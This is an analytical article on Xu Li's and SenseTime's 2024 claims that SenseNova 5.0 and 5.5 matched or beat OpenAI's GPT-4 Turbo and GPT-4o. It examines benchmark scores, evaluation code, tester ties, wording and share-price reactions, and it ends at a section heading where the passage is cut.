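# Xu Li's claims that SenseTime's SenseNova models match or beat GPT-4

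## SenseTime, the GPT-4 models and the tests used to compare them

Xu Li is chairman and chief executive of SenseTime, a Chinese artificial intelligence company that makes the SenseNova family of models. At launches in April 2024, July 2024 and April 2025, Xu and SenseTime said the newest SenseNova models matched or beat models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. They compared SenseNova 5.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 5.5 with GPT-4o, and V6 with GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5. Much of the evidence was scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. These scores depend on the testing software and the exact model version as well as on the model's ability.

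Xu, a computer vision researcher by training, co-founded SenseTime in 2014. The company was strongest in facial recognition, and sales to Chinese government surveillance projects put it on several US sanctions lists, according to *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* (2024), from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. That business then shrank, with "smart city" contracts falling from 30% of revenue in 2022 to less than 10% in 2023, while generative AI's share rose from 10% to 35%. SenseTime lost 6.49 billion yuan in 2023. It made its turn to language models public on 10 April that year, when Xu presented SenseNova and a chatbot, SenseChat, in Shanghai. Caixin's *China's SenseTime Unveils Latest Challenger to ChatGPT* (2023) describes how he had the chatbot tell a story about a cat catching fish and write computer code from plain requests. Cao and Ren reported from the launch for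 the South China Morning Post that Xu expected business customers to come before consumers. Test tables often list SenseTime's language model under the chatbot's name, with SenseChat V4 belonging to SenseNova 4.0 and SenseChat V5 to SenseNova 5.0.

### The OpenAI models and their ages

OpenAI launched the original GPT-4 in March 2023 (Fortune, 2025), on the 14th according to ScriptByAI, a site with a timeline of OpenAI products. The later dates in this table come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, its list of releases to software developers.

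| OpenAI model | Release | SenseTime's comparison | Age at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | SenseChat V4, February 2024 | almost 11 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo | preview 6 November 2023; updated preview 25 January 2024; general release 9 April 2024 | SenseNova 5.0, April 2024 | five and a half months from the first preview, two weeks from the general release |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | SenseNova 5.5, July 2024; SenseNova V6, April 2025 | about two months; about 11 months |
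| o1 | preview 12 September 2024; full model for developers 17 December 2024 | SenseNova V6, April 2025 | about four months from the full model |
| GPT-4.5 | research preview 27 February 2025 | SenseNova V6, April 2025 | under two months |

The name GPT-4 Turbo covers several versions, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, scores separately. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* gives the April version 47% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems and the January preview 40%. The April version ranked first of the 47 models that Epoch AI tracked at its release, so a company that claimed to match it two weeks later was claiming to match the best model available, which was harder than matching the January preview.

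The models also differ in type. GPT-4o is multimodal, meaning it accepts images and sound as well as text. The o1 model is a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-4.5 is newer than o1 but does not reason this way, which makes it weaker at mathematics. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that it scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 87.3% for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. A rival's reasoning model could therefore beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and still score below OpenAI's best model.

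All of these models are now old. The April version of GPT-4 Turbo has since fallen to 177th of 248 in Epoch AI's ranking. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Software called evaluation code runs a benchmark. For MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, the code puts each question in a prompt, often after a few solved examples ("5-shot" means five). It sends the prompt to the model, which can reply up to a set length, then finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

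Each of those steps can change the score without any change to the model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) varied them one at a time on openly available models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a limit of eight tokens (word fragments) per reply, because the limit cut off nearly every reply before the answer. It scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Three rules for finding the final number in the same saved replies gave scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's score ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% depending on the order of the same five examples.

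A competent tester would notice many failures of that size, but small differences are harder to catch. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on MMLU in three sound ways and got 77.2% with no examples, 75.2% with five, and 75.8% by reading off the probability that the model gave to each answer letter, a spread of two points. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a different type of language model, re-ran 18 published evaluations with its own code and reports a median difference of about two points from the published figures, with differences of roughly 13 points on two coding tests. SenseTime's lead over GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU in April 2024 was little more than one point.

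Running the same test with different code can also change which model comes first. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) cites a comparison of three independent implementations of MMLU, which gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. It adds that the best style of prompt varies from model to model, so giving every model the same prompt does not treat them equally. As a remedy, *OLMES* (2024) proposes a common standard that fixes the exact prompt format and the other settings, and applies it to 15 models across ten benchmarks.

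A comparison is fairer when a company runs its own model and its rival's through the same code than when it copies the rival's score from elsewhere. But the company still chooses the code, the benchmarks and the version of the rival model, so outside testers matter. Two Chinese testers appear repeatedly in SenseTime's claims.

### OpenCompass and SuperCLUE

OpenCompass belongs to the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which launched it in July 2023 and released version 2.0 on 30 January 2024. It covers tests in English and Chinese. It is the only Chinese tool among the four that Meta recommends for evaluation, according to *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* (Liu, 2024), a report for the business news service Yicai.

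OpenCompass is both a set of leaderboards and the open-source code for running the evaluations. The laboratory chose which models to test for its January 2024 ranking, and it acknowledged that it had left out some developers and said it would add more. But anyone can download the code and run it on their own model, and SenseTime told ChinaTalk that it had done so for SenseNova 5.0. An "OpenCompass score" may therefore come from the laboratory or from a company that tested its own model.

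The laboratory is also SenseTime's partner. The two developed a multimodal model, Intern 2.5, with three universities (China Daily, *SenseTime unveils open-source AI model amid ChatGPT boom*, 2023). In January 2024 they released InternLM2, a language model built with the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University (Liu, *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*, 2024). The laboratory published its new OpenCompass ranking less than two weeks after Liu's report.

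SenseTime and the laboratory are very probably also linked through one person, Lin Dahua. Liu's report on that ranking quotes Lin Dahua as a scientist at the laboratory. A later SenseTime release about a first place in OpenCompass's multimodal ranking quotes Lin Dahua as the company's co-founder, executive director and chief scientist. Neither text mentions the other post, but the shared name and field, and the joint projects, make it very unlikely that these are two people.

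None of this shows that anyone adjusted a score in SenseTime's favour, and in January 2024 Lin publicly stressed how far Chinese models had to go. But OpenCompass comes from a close collaborator of SenseTime, so a high ranking on it is weaker evidence than the same ranking from an independent tester would be.

SuperCLUE tests only in Chinese. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), who described it in *SuperCLUE*, worked at Westlake University and at CLUE, a group that builds Chinese-language benchmarks. (These are Liang Xu and Anqi Li, not SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li.) The original version had 600 open questions and multiple-choice counterparts for half of them. For each open question, GPT-4 compared the tested model's answer with ChatGPT's and picked the better one or declared a tie.

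GPT-4 was also tested and easily came first. On the open questions it beat or tied ChatGPT 94.64% of the time, compared with 57.94% for MiniMax, the best Chinese model. On multiple choice the same two models were only ten points apart, at 70.67% and 60.67%. Two models can therefore score close together on multiple choice and far apart on written answers, which matters when a company offers multiple-choice scores as proof of parity.

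By April 2024 SuperCLUE had grown to 2,194 questions and 32 models. According to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024), an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, four AI judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, marked each answer from 1 to 5, and the team checked 100 questions by hand and found 93.8% agreement on average. This set-up could bias the results in either direction. An OpenAI judge may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own, while ChinaTalk argues that questions in Chinese should help Chinese developers.

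Developers can submit models for a SuperCLUE ranking before a deadline. SenseTime said that SenseChat V5 was missing from the April 2024 table because of this deadline. An earlier model, SenseChat V3, had topped the ranking in September 2023.

It is unclear whether SuperCLUE takes money from the firms it ranks. Ding describes its creators as university researchers and does not discuss their funding. CLUE's public code page lists specialised tests for safety, the car industry and AI agents. Companies might pay for such tests, but the list is not evidence that any did.

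### What *duibiao* means

SenseTime's Chinese announcements often use the verb *duibiao* (对标), usually translated as "to benchmark against". It can mean that a product is comparable with another, but also that its makers measured it against the other or merely aimed to match it. *率先完成“云、端、边”全栈布局!大模型性能对标GPT-4 Turbo,商汤“日日新SenseNova 5.0”全面升级* (2024), which SenseTime released in Chinese and English on 23 April 2024, shows how loosely the verb can be translated.

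| Chinese text | Close translation | SenseTime's English |
|---|---|---|
| 大模型性能对标GPT-4 Turbo (headline) | model performance benchmarked against GPT-4 Turbo | "on Par with GPT-4 Turbo" |
| 综合能力全面对标GPT-4 Turbo | overall ability benchmarked across the board against GPT-4 Turbo | "matches the overall capability of GPT-4 Turbo" |
| 性能对标GPT-4 Turbo (section heading) | performance benchmarked against GPT-4 Turbo | "outperforms GPT-4 Turbo" |
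| 主流客观评测上达到或超越 GPT-4 Turbo | reaches or surpasses GPT-4 Turbo on mainstream objective tests | "matching or surpassing GPT-4 Turbo in mainstream objective assessments" |

The same Chinese verb is translated as "on par" in one heading and "outperforms" in another. Only the last row contains a plain claim in Chinese, using verbs that mean "reach" and "surpass", and that claim is limited to test results. That is the version to hold SenseTime to, because readers can check it. All four lines are company text, not quotations from Xu.

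### Chinese models before April 2024

Before SenseTime made its claims, the Chinese search company Baidu had also claimed to match GPT-4. In a speech on 17 October 2023, its chief executive, Robin Li, presented ERNIE Bot 4.0 and called its general abilities "by no means inferior compared to GPT-4" (Pan, 2023). *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023), a Bloomberg article carried by Fortune, treated this as a bid for the lead among Chinese developers. Three weeks later OpenAI released the first preview of a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, which Baidu's comparison had not covered.

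The OpenCompass ranking of January 2024 tested the newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, which came first with 61.8 points out of 100. ERNIE Bot 4.0, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and GLM-4, from the start-up Zhipu AI, scored just below it. Chen Kai, a scientist at the Shanghai laboratory, warned Yicai that the small gap did not mean the models were nearly equal, because the total score combined many abilities. Chen said the Chinese models were close to GPT-4 Turbo in knowledge and language but had a long way to go in reasoning. Lin added that many Chinese chatbots worked only in customer service and casual chat, where a wrong answer does little harm.

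A week later, on 6 February 2024, SenseTime itself claimed that SenseChat V4 performed "neck-and-neck with GPT-4" overall and did better in coding and in understanding long texts. The company cited OpenCompass for the overall comparison but did not state whether it or the laboratory had run the tests. For coding, it gave scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. SenseChat V4 scored 75.6% and GPT-4 scored 74.4%, or 124 and 122 problems solved, and a difference of two problems is too small to establish a lead. SenseTime also did not state which version of GPT-4 it used for comparison, although GPT-4 Turbo had been available for three months.

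Some evidence from these months did favour Chinese models. A Tsinghua University centre and the Zhongguancun Laboratory compared 14 models in the March 2024 edition of their SuperBench report. Huanqiu's *清华大模型报告* (2024), an article that dwells on Baidu's successes, reports that ERNIE Bot 4.0 led on understanding Chinese, more than a point ahead of the GPT-4 models, and beat GPT-4 Turbo at reading comprehension. These wins were on parts of the test, several of them in Chinese, which fits Chen's account of strong language and weaker reasoning.

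SuperCLUE's April 2024 table gave a broader comparison in Chinese, the language in which Chinese developers should have had the advantage. GPT-4 Turbo finished more than four points ahead of the best-placed Chinese models, ERNIE Bot 4.0 and Baichuan3, the latter from the start-up Baichuan. Strictly, this does not refute Robin Li, who had compared his model with the older GPT-4. SenseTime announced SenseNova 5.0 in the same month.

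## SenseNova 5.0 against GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024

SenseTime launched SenseNova 5.0 at its Tech Day in Shanghai on 23 April 2024. In the English half of its bilingual release, SenseTime said in one place that the model was "on par" with GPT-4 Turbo, in another that it "outperforms" GPT-4 Turbo, and in a third that it was "matching or surpassing" GPT-4 Turbo, depending on the test. The third claim covers knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding, but the sentence does not name the tests or give the scores, which SenseTime put on a slide.

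A separate English release from the same day (SenseTime, 2024) listed improvements in the same four abilities but did not mention GPT-4 Turbo. SenseTime's *Business Update on the Launch of SenseNova 5.0* (2024), a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange dated 24 April, used a milder phrase for investors, describing the model's performance as "generally comparable to GPT-4 Turbo". By July, SenseTime (2024) was calling SenseNova 5.0 the first large model in China "on par with GPT-4's capabilities", which is a claim to match an older model than GPT-4 Turbo.

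### What Xu said

Both releases quote one sentence from Xu, about the scaling law (the observation that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power) and a plan to build the model in three layers: knowledge, reasoning and execution. Neither release quotes him on GPT-4 Turbo.

ChinaTalk reported that Xu "proudly declared" that SenseNova 5.0 "matches or surpasses GPT-4 Turbo in mainstream objective assessments". The bilingual release contains an almost identical sentence as company text, so ChinaTalk may have taken the words from there and credited them to Xu. Bloomberg's *China's SenseTime Soars 36% After Unveiling Latest AI Model* (2024) also credits Xu with saying that the model's linguistic and creative abilities had "significantly" improved, which is company text in the releases. Liu (2024), in *SenseTime Leaps After Chinese AI Firm Releases Updated LLM*, attributed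 the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo to "company sources".

Xu introduced the new model on stage, according to a photo caption in the English release. He also showed three video clips that a SenseTime model had generated, and stressed how closely a user could control the characters, actions and scenes. In the other remark that ChinaTalk quotes, he said SenseTime had concentrated on the model itself the year before and was now focusing more on its uses in various industries. Xu may well have made the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo aloud, since it was the headline of his company's launch, but the wording can be confidently traced only to SenseTime.

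### The MMLU scores

ChinaTalk examined SenseTime's slide, which showed SenseChat V5, the language model of SenseNova 5.0, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on several benchmarks, including MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, and the programming test HumanEval. On MMLU with five solved examples, SenseChat V5 scored 84.76% and GPT-4 Turbo 83.61%. ChinaTalk noticed that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave a score of 86.4%, which would put OpenAI's model ahead, and asked SenseTime about the difference.

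SenseTime replied that it had used OpenCompass's open-source evaluation code, and that GPT-4 Turbo does score 83.61% there. ChinaTalk accepted the explanation and wrote that it had no reason to think SenseTime had faked the data, but advised treating all such figures with caution.

SenseTime's method was better than common practice at the time. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a week after the launch, criticises most developers for not reporting that they used open-source code for their MMLU scores. It adds that OpenAI tested private snapshots of GPT-4, which outsiders cannot obtain. OpenAI's 86.4% is therefore harder to check than the 83.61% that SenseTime used.

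ChinaTalk's comparison also mixes two models. The 86.4% is for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and the 83.61% is for GPT-4 Turbo. The 2.8-point difference could come from the model, the evaluation code or both, but it is still more than twice SenseTime's lead.

OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 Turbo allow a closer comparison. iClarified's *OpenAI Releases New 'GPT-4 Turbo' Model to Paid ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI published a small library of evaluation code alongside the new version, and that the results included MMLU. A later copy of the library's results table, *simple evals*, lists the three versions of GPT-4 Turbo separately.

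| Model | MMLU score | Evaluation code |
|---|---|---|
| SenseChat V5 | 84.76% | OpenCompass |
| GPT-4 Turbo, version not stated | 83.61% | OpenCompass |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 preview | 84.7% | OpenAI's library |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 preview | 85.4% | OpenAI's library |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 86.7% | OpenAI's library |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4% | OpenAI's technical report |

Whichever version SenseTime used, GPT-4 Turbo scores between 1.1 and 3.1 points higher with OpenAI's code than with OpenCompass's, a difference about as large as SenseTime's whole lead, or larger. Against OpenAI's figures, SenseChat V5 ties with the November preview and trails the April version by almost two points. SenseChat V5 might also have scored higher with OpenAI's code, so this does not prove that it was the weaker model. Still, a lead this small could easily disappear with a change of code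 or version. The MMLU scores are good evidence that the two models were close, but they give little support to the claim that SenseChat V5 "outperforms" GPT-4 Turbo.

*Alibaba Cloud Upgrades Tongyi Qianwen to Take on GPT-4 Turbo* (Chen, 2024) reports that on 9 May 2024 Alibaba announced that its Tongyi Qianwen 2.5 had scored 50 on OpenCompass, the same as GPT-4 Turbo, and called it the first Chinese model to do so. Alibaba's claim to be first need not contradict SenseTime's claim, because Alibaba was citing an overall score on the platform and the Shanghai laboratory may not yet have ranked SenseChat V5.

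### ChinaTalk's hands-on test

ChinaTalk also tried the model, using SenseTime's public chat page from 2 to 6 May 2024. It gave mathematical problems to SenseChat V5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, and repeated them to see how consistent the answers were. It called its method "not very rigorous". It could not confirm which model was behind the chat page, and it did not test the version SenseTime offers to software developers. It also did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, although OpenAI had by then given paying ChatGPT users the new GPT-4 Turbo.

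In one of the problems, which came from SenseTime's release, a girl drinks half of a full cup of coffee and fills the cup up with water, drinks half of that and fills it up with water again, then drinks it all. Does she drink more coffee or more water? She drinks the same amount of each, one cup of coffee and two half-cups of water. SenseTime reported that its model had answered correctly, and presented the puzzle as a comparison with "GPT-4", not GPT-4 Turbo. ChinaTalk confirmed that SenseChat V5 got it right and that GPT-4 and Claude 3 did not.

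The advantage shrank when ChinaTalk reworded the puzzle to ask for the total volume of each liquid. SenseChat V5 and Claude 3 both answered correctly, and the GPT models sometimes did, more often in Chinese than in English. ChinaTalk wondered whether Chinese training data contained more puzzles of this kind, though Kimi failed the reworded version in Chinese. A single puzzle a company picked for its own launch is very weak evidence of better reasoning.

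The other problems did not produce a clear winner either:

| Problem | SenseChat V5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1,000 kg of apples after drying from 99% to 98% water (500 kg) | correct | all correct |
| Turning off five lit bulbs in a row of 100, where each switch also flips the neighbouring bulbs | wrong | all wrong |
| An integral that requires choosing the right method | consistently correct | GPT-4 and Kimi consistently correct; GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 wrong about half the time |
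| Rational roots of a polynomial | correct, but only after repeated requests to do the calculation | GPT-4 and Kimi correct at once; Claude 3 correct only in Chinese; GPT-3.5 sometimes wrong |
| Naming a technique from the calculus of variations from its description | correct | all correct |
| The coin rotation paradox, about how often a coin turns as it rolls around another | always wrong | GPT-4 and Claude 3 sometimes correct |

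The bulb problem can be solved by pressing switches 2 and 100. SenseChat V5 worked out that switch 2 would turn off the first three bulbs, but then began flipping other switches at random. ChinaTalk found no mathematical problem that only SenseChat V5 could solve. However, it found the model more consistent than some rivals, with fewer random calculation errors, and considered that promising in comparison with GPT-4.

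As a product, SenseChat V5 was further behind its American rival. It refused to answer prompts in English. SenseTime told ChinaTalk that the model could handle English but that the company had not yet opened this to the public because demand for Chinese was higher. MMLU is an English test, so users of the chat page could not try the ability behind SenseTime's best-known score. The page also limited each message to about 2,000 Chinese characters, too few for a longish news article, although SenseTime advertised a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 200,000 tokens. The longer window was available only to developers or through uploaded documents. SenseTime called the message limit "merely a front-end design choice". The chatbot had no web search, could not cite sources, and sometimes broke off an answer with a "network busy" message. Image analysis worked well,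 and ChinaTalk praised how easily users could keep their data out of training.

SenseChat V5 was heavily censored. It would not give basic facts about the Cultural Revolution, Xi Jinping's birth year or the name of China's president, though it answered the same questions about Joe Biden and the United States. After a refusal, the site closed the conversation and did not save it. An answer about US-China relations stopped partway through, which suggests that SenseTime filtered the model's output as well as the user's questions. Kimi would often answer historical questions that made SenseChat V5 end the chat. Such filters count against a claim to match another model's "overall capability", though they do not make a model worse at mathematics.

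After a few days of informal testing, ChinaTalk concluded that SenseChat V5 "seems like a pretty good model", with reasoning at least close to that of GPT-4 or Claude 3. But it thought even Chinese office workers might prefer Kimi, which worked in both languages and could search the web. These findings give limited support to SenseTime's claim about reasoning, but not to a claim about the product as a whole.

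### SuperCLUE's result in May 2024

In May, SuperCLUE gave SenseChat V5, which was not in the April table, a score of 80.03. GPT-4-Turbo-0125, the January preview, scored 79.13, and GPT-4 on OpenAI's website scored 75.32. The Chinese-language article *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好* took these figures from a SenseTime announcement. The roughly 2,194 questions ranged from calculation and logic to role-play and safety.

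SenseChat V5 had the best score in many of these categories and was well above the average of Chinese models in all of them, especially in handling long texts. In coding, it was clearly behind GPT-4, also trailed Claude 3 Opus, and was about level with Meta's Llama 3 70B. SenseTime had claimed to match or surpass GPT-4 Turbo in four abilities, including coding, but the coding claim did not hold on this test.

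The overall lead of 0.9 points is also small enough to be chance. The following estimate is rough because it assumes that SuperCLUE marked every answer either right or wrong. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 0.85 points for *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 2,194. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, or about 1.2 points. A different set of equally hard questions could therefore have reversed the order.

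SuperCLUE's judges gave graded marks, and both models answered the same questions, which should make the true standard error smaller. But even if it were half as large, the lead would be only one and a half standard errors, short of the two that statisticians usually require, so the result is best read as a tie between the models in Chinese.

The tie was also with an old version of GPT-4 Turbo, the January preview, which OpenAI had replaced two weeks before SenseTime's launch. The April version scores between 1.3 and 8.9 points higher on each of the six tests for which *simple evals* has results for both. SuperCLUE uses different tests, so these results cannot predict what the April version would have scored there, but they make it doubtful that SenseChat V5 would have kept its lead.

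Even so, this is the strongest evidence for SenseTime's claim, because an outside group chose and marked the questions. A Chinese model had matched a recent GPT-4 Turbo in Chinese, only a month after SuperCLUE found a gap of more than four points.

### The share price

Without waiting for outside tests, investors pushed SenseTime's shares up as much as 36% on 24 April, the day after the launch, before trading stopped at 11:15 a.m. The shares ended the day up 31.1% at HK$0.80, as Liu reported under a headline that said the model "Can Outsmart GPT-4 Turbo". SenseTime told the exchange in a filing that it knew of no reason for the movement other than the launch. Trading resumed the next day and the shares rose another 3.8%, according to Yicai's *SenseTime Jumps After Chinese AI Startup Debuts New Version of AI Model*. By 3 May the price had reached HK$1.58, up 172% from 19 April.

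Before the rise, SenseTime's shares had lost more than 80% of their value since the company went public in 2021, and they had touched a record low on the Friday before the launch. They were also among the Hong Kong technology shares that investors had bet against most heavily. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the bank Union Bancaire Privée, told Bloomberg that there was "very little detail to warrant such a move" other than low expectations and an oversold stock. Shen Meng, a director at the investment bank Chanson & Co., said many Chinese companies relied on marketing to keep their models in the news.

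Brokers were more enthusiastic. Haitong International wrote that SenseNova 5.0 outperformed GPT-4 Turbo in Chinese and set a target price of HK$1.50, according to Longport's *Understanding the Market* (2024). Its affiliate Haitong Securities had launched a financial model with SenseTime at the same Tech Day, so Haitong International was not a neutral judge. It based its valuation on SenseTime's assets because it thought the company's AI infrastructure and language models were still far from profitable.

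## SenseNova 5.5 against GPT-4o, July 2024

SenseTime launched SenseNova 5.5 on 5 July 2024 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, ten weeks after SenseNova 5.0 and less than two months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Xu compared the new model's test scores with GPT-4o's, and the company also compared live conversation, which it demonstrated with a multimodal model, SenseNova 5o. The comparisons had a commercial use. DailyAI's *SenseNova 5.5* (2024) reports that OpenAI was about to block developers in China from its models, and that SenseTime offered 50 million free tokens and migration help to business customers who switched.

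SenseTime (2024) published an English release the day after the launch, and returned to the subject in August in SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2024* (2024). The claims differ in strength:

| Date | Speaker | SenseTime model | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Xu, paraphrased by reporters | SenseNova 5.5 | ahead of GPT-4o on five of eight key measures |
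| 6 July | company release | SenseNova 5.5 | "interactivity and multiple core indicators are on par with GPT-4o" |
| 6 July | company release | SenseNova 5o | "on par with GPT-4o's streaming interaction capabilities" |
| 27 August | interim results | SenseNova 5.5 | "comprehensive performance and real-time interactive experiences comparable to GPT-4o" |

Xu claimed a lead over GPT-4o, but SenseTime itself claimed only parity, at first on "multiple core indicators". By August it was claiming parity on "comprehensive performance", without citing any new test. The August claim is weaker in Chinese than in English, because SenseTime's *2024中期報告* (2024) uses *duibiao* ("benchmark against") where the English text has "comparable to".

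### Five of eight measures

The count comes from a South China Morning Post report by Cao and Jiang, *China’s AI competition deepens as SenseTime, Alibaba claim progress at AI show*. They wrote that Xu claimed the lead and cited data from OpenCompass. They did not quote him on this, but their report still ties the claim to Xu more firmly than any source does for the April comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. SenseTime's release omits the count and quotes Xu only on interactivity and the shift to multimodal models.

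MSPoweruser's *SenseNova 5.5 is a testament that Chinese AI firms shouldn't be underestimated* lists three of the eight measures: MathVista (mathematical problems with diagrams and charts), MMStar (questions that require looking at a picture) and OCRBench (reading text in images). These tests require a model that accepts images, so Xu's comparison was apparently not limited to language models, as SenseTime's comparison of MMLU scores in April had been. Xu probably meant the eight benchmarks that OpenCompass's multimodal leaderboard averaged that summer, which were these three plus MMBench, MMMU, AI2D, HallusionBench and MMVet.

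If so, SenseTime did not pick the tests to suit its model. DailyAI suspected that it had, and would have preferred GPQA, HumanEval and MATH, which test science, coding and mathematics. But those are text tests, so they would have shown whether SenseTime's language model had caught up with GPT-4o, which is a different question.

It is unclear who ran the tests. MSPoweruser credits OpenCompass with the evaluation, while Cao and Jiang mention only OpenCompass "data". In April, SenseTime ran OpenCompass's code itself, as it told ChinaTalk, and it may have done so again. A result from the Shanghai laboratory would be somewhat better evidence, though the laboratory is SenseTime's research partner. Identifying the GPT-4o version is less of a problem than identifying the GPT-4 Turbo version was in April, because OpenAI had released only one version of GPT-4o to developers by July, the May 2024 one.

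SenseTime showed scores in a chart, which DailyAI reprinted, but gave no figures in its release. The press reports repeat the count but give neither model's scores and do not name the three measures on which GPT-4o did better.

A count of wins is a poor substitute for scores because it ignores the size of each win. A model that leads by one point on five tests and trails by five points on three wins "five of eight" but is 1.25 points behind on average. Five wins can also easily come from luck. If two models are equally good and chance alone decides each of eight separate tests, the probability that a given model wins at least five is 93/256, or about 36%. Xu's count therefore fits the release's "on par" claim at least as well as it fits a real lead.

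### The "30% improvement"

SenseTime also announced a "30% improvement in overall performance" over SenseNova 5.0 but did not explain how it measured this. Sun (2024), in *SenseTime Unveils Upgraded SenseNova 5.5 Large Model, China's Answer to GPT-4o*, calls the 30% figure an average, and the interim results add only the word "approximately".

The Decoder's *SenseTime unveils SenseNova 5o, China's first real-time multimodal AI model* and Yang's *SenseTime unveils updated large language model* (2024) report that mathematical reasoning improved by 31.5%, English by 53.8% and instruction following by 26.8%. These gains average 37.4%, so if the 30% is an average, it must include other areas with smaller gains or weight these three unequally.

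It is also unclear what the percentages measure. They cannot be increases in the scores SenseTime advertised in April, because SenseChat V5 had scored 84.76% on MMLU, and a score 30% higher would be 110%. If the company meant 30% fewer mistakes, the MMLU score would rise to about 89%, a substantial but possible gain. It could also have used harder tests on which 5.0 had scored low. Without knowing the tests and the unit, readers cannot tell from the figure how close 5.5 came to GPT-4o.

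Better mathematics is plausible because SenseTime trained 5.5 partly on large amounts of synthetic "reasoning chain" data, or machine-written worked solutions. Haitong International's *商汤科技(0020.HK)* (2024), a broker's note, says the company checked each step of these solutions. Xu emphasised the same method at the conference. Cao and Jiang quote him as saying that the key for China was "how to construct high-level thinking logic based on synthetic data" in particular industries.

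### SenseNova 5o and the demonstration

OpenAI had shown GPT-4o talking with people in real time while it watched them through a phone camera. SenseTime staged a similar demonstration. A staff member greeted SenseNova 5o, which inferred from the words on his badge strap that he was at the conference. It also described a toy puppy and its cap with the SenseTime logo, and summarised a page of a book. *SenseTime wants to create "Super Moment"* (Liu Baodan, 2024) reports that staff also drew a rabbit and gave it a wider smile, and the model noticed that the rabbit looked happier.

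The demonstration showed that SenseTime had a working system that combined speech with live video, but not that the system matched GPT-4o. In *SenseTime Sinks Despite Chinese AI Firm Launching Updated LLM*, Liu (2024), a reporter for Yicai, estimated that answers took two to three seconds. OpenAI had reported an average of about a third of a second for GPT-4o's spoken replies. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI's is an average for audio and Liu's is an estimate from a demonstration with video, but a difference of that size would be obvious in conversation. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI had presented abilities beyond speech, particularly image generation, which SenseTime did not mention.

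Lu Lewei, a research director at SenseTime, told Liu Baodan that the company had been working on such a model since late 2023. He said a single model handled sound, video and images from input to output, instead of passing them between separate systems. If that is right, 5o resembled GPT-4o in design as well as in its demonstration, but this is the company's own account and does not establish that the two performed equally well.

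Outsiders had no good way to check the claim, because SenseTime was in effect comparing its own demonstration with OpenAI's. SenseTime's release gave no date for public access to 5o, and the launch coverage describes staged interactions, not independent use. OpenAI's live mode was not generally available either, and four days after the launch DailyAI complained that it was still waiting for access.

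In August, SenseTime reported that it had put "SenseNova 5.5" into vehicles and cut the delay before the first frame to 60 milliseconds. This is some evidence that the model was used outside the conference hall, but not that it matched GPT-4o. The vehicle model that Haitong International described in July had eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), compared with the 600 billion that Sun gives for SenseNova 5.5. A small model can respond quickly without being as capable as a large one.

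### Investors and the "super moment"

SenseTime's shares fell 16.1% on the day of the launch, closing at HK$1.35. Liu reported the fall without giving a cause, and it should not be taken as investors' judgment of the model. The closing price implies a price of about HK$1.61 the day before, up from HK$1.32 on 20 June. A week before the launch, SenseTime had completed a sale of 1.67 billion new shares at HK$1.20 each, according to its interim report. Some investors could therefore have sold for a large, quick profit, but there is no evidence that this caused the fall.

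Haitong International kept its target price of HK$1.50 and accepted the comparison with GPT-4o. It argued that the gap between leading American and Chinese models had shrunk from more than five months at the April launch to two. But these are gaps between announcements, so they measure progress only if SenseTime's claims of parity are true. SenseTime also lists Haitong International Capital as its compliance adviser, another tie between the two firms.

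Xu was cautious about AI as a whole. Liu Baodan quotes him as saying that "we are still far from that truly industry-shaking 'super moment'". The exact words are uncertain because the quotation comes from a translated article on an investor site, but Liu's report for Yicai supports the substance. In it, Xu says that breakthrough moments will require better reasoning, more natural interaction and more control over what chatbots generate. He was talking about AI's effect on industry, so this does not contradict his claim about eight tests.

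### Outside tests

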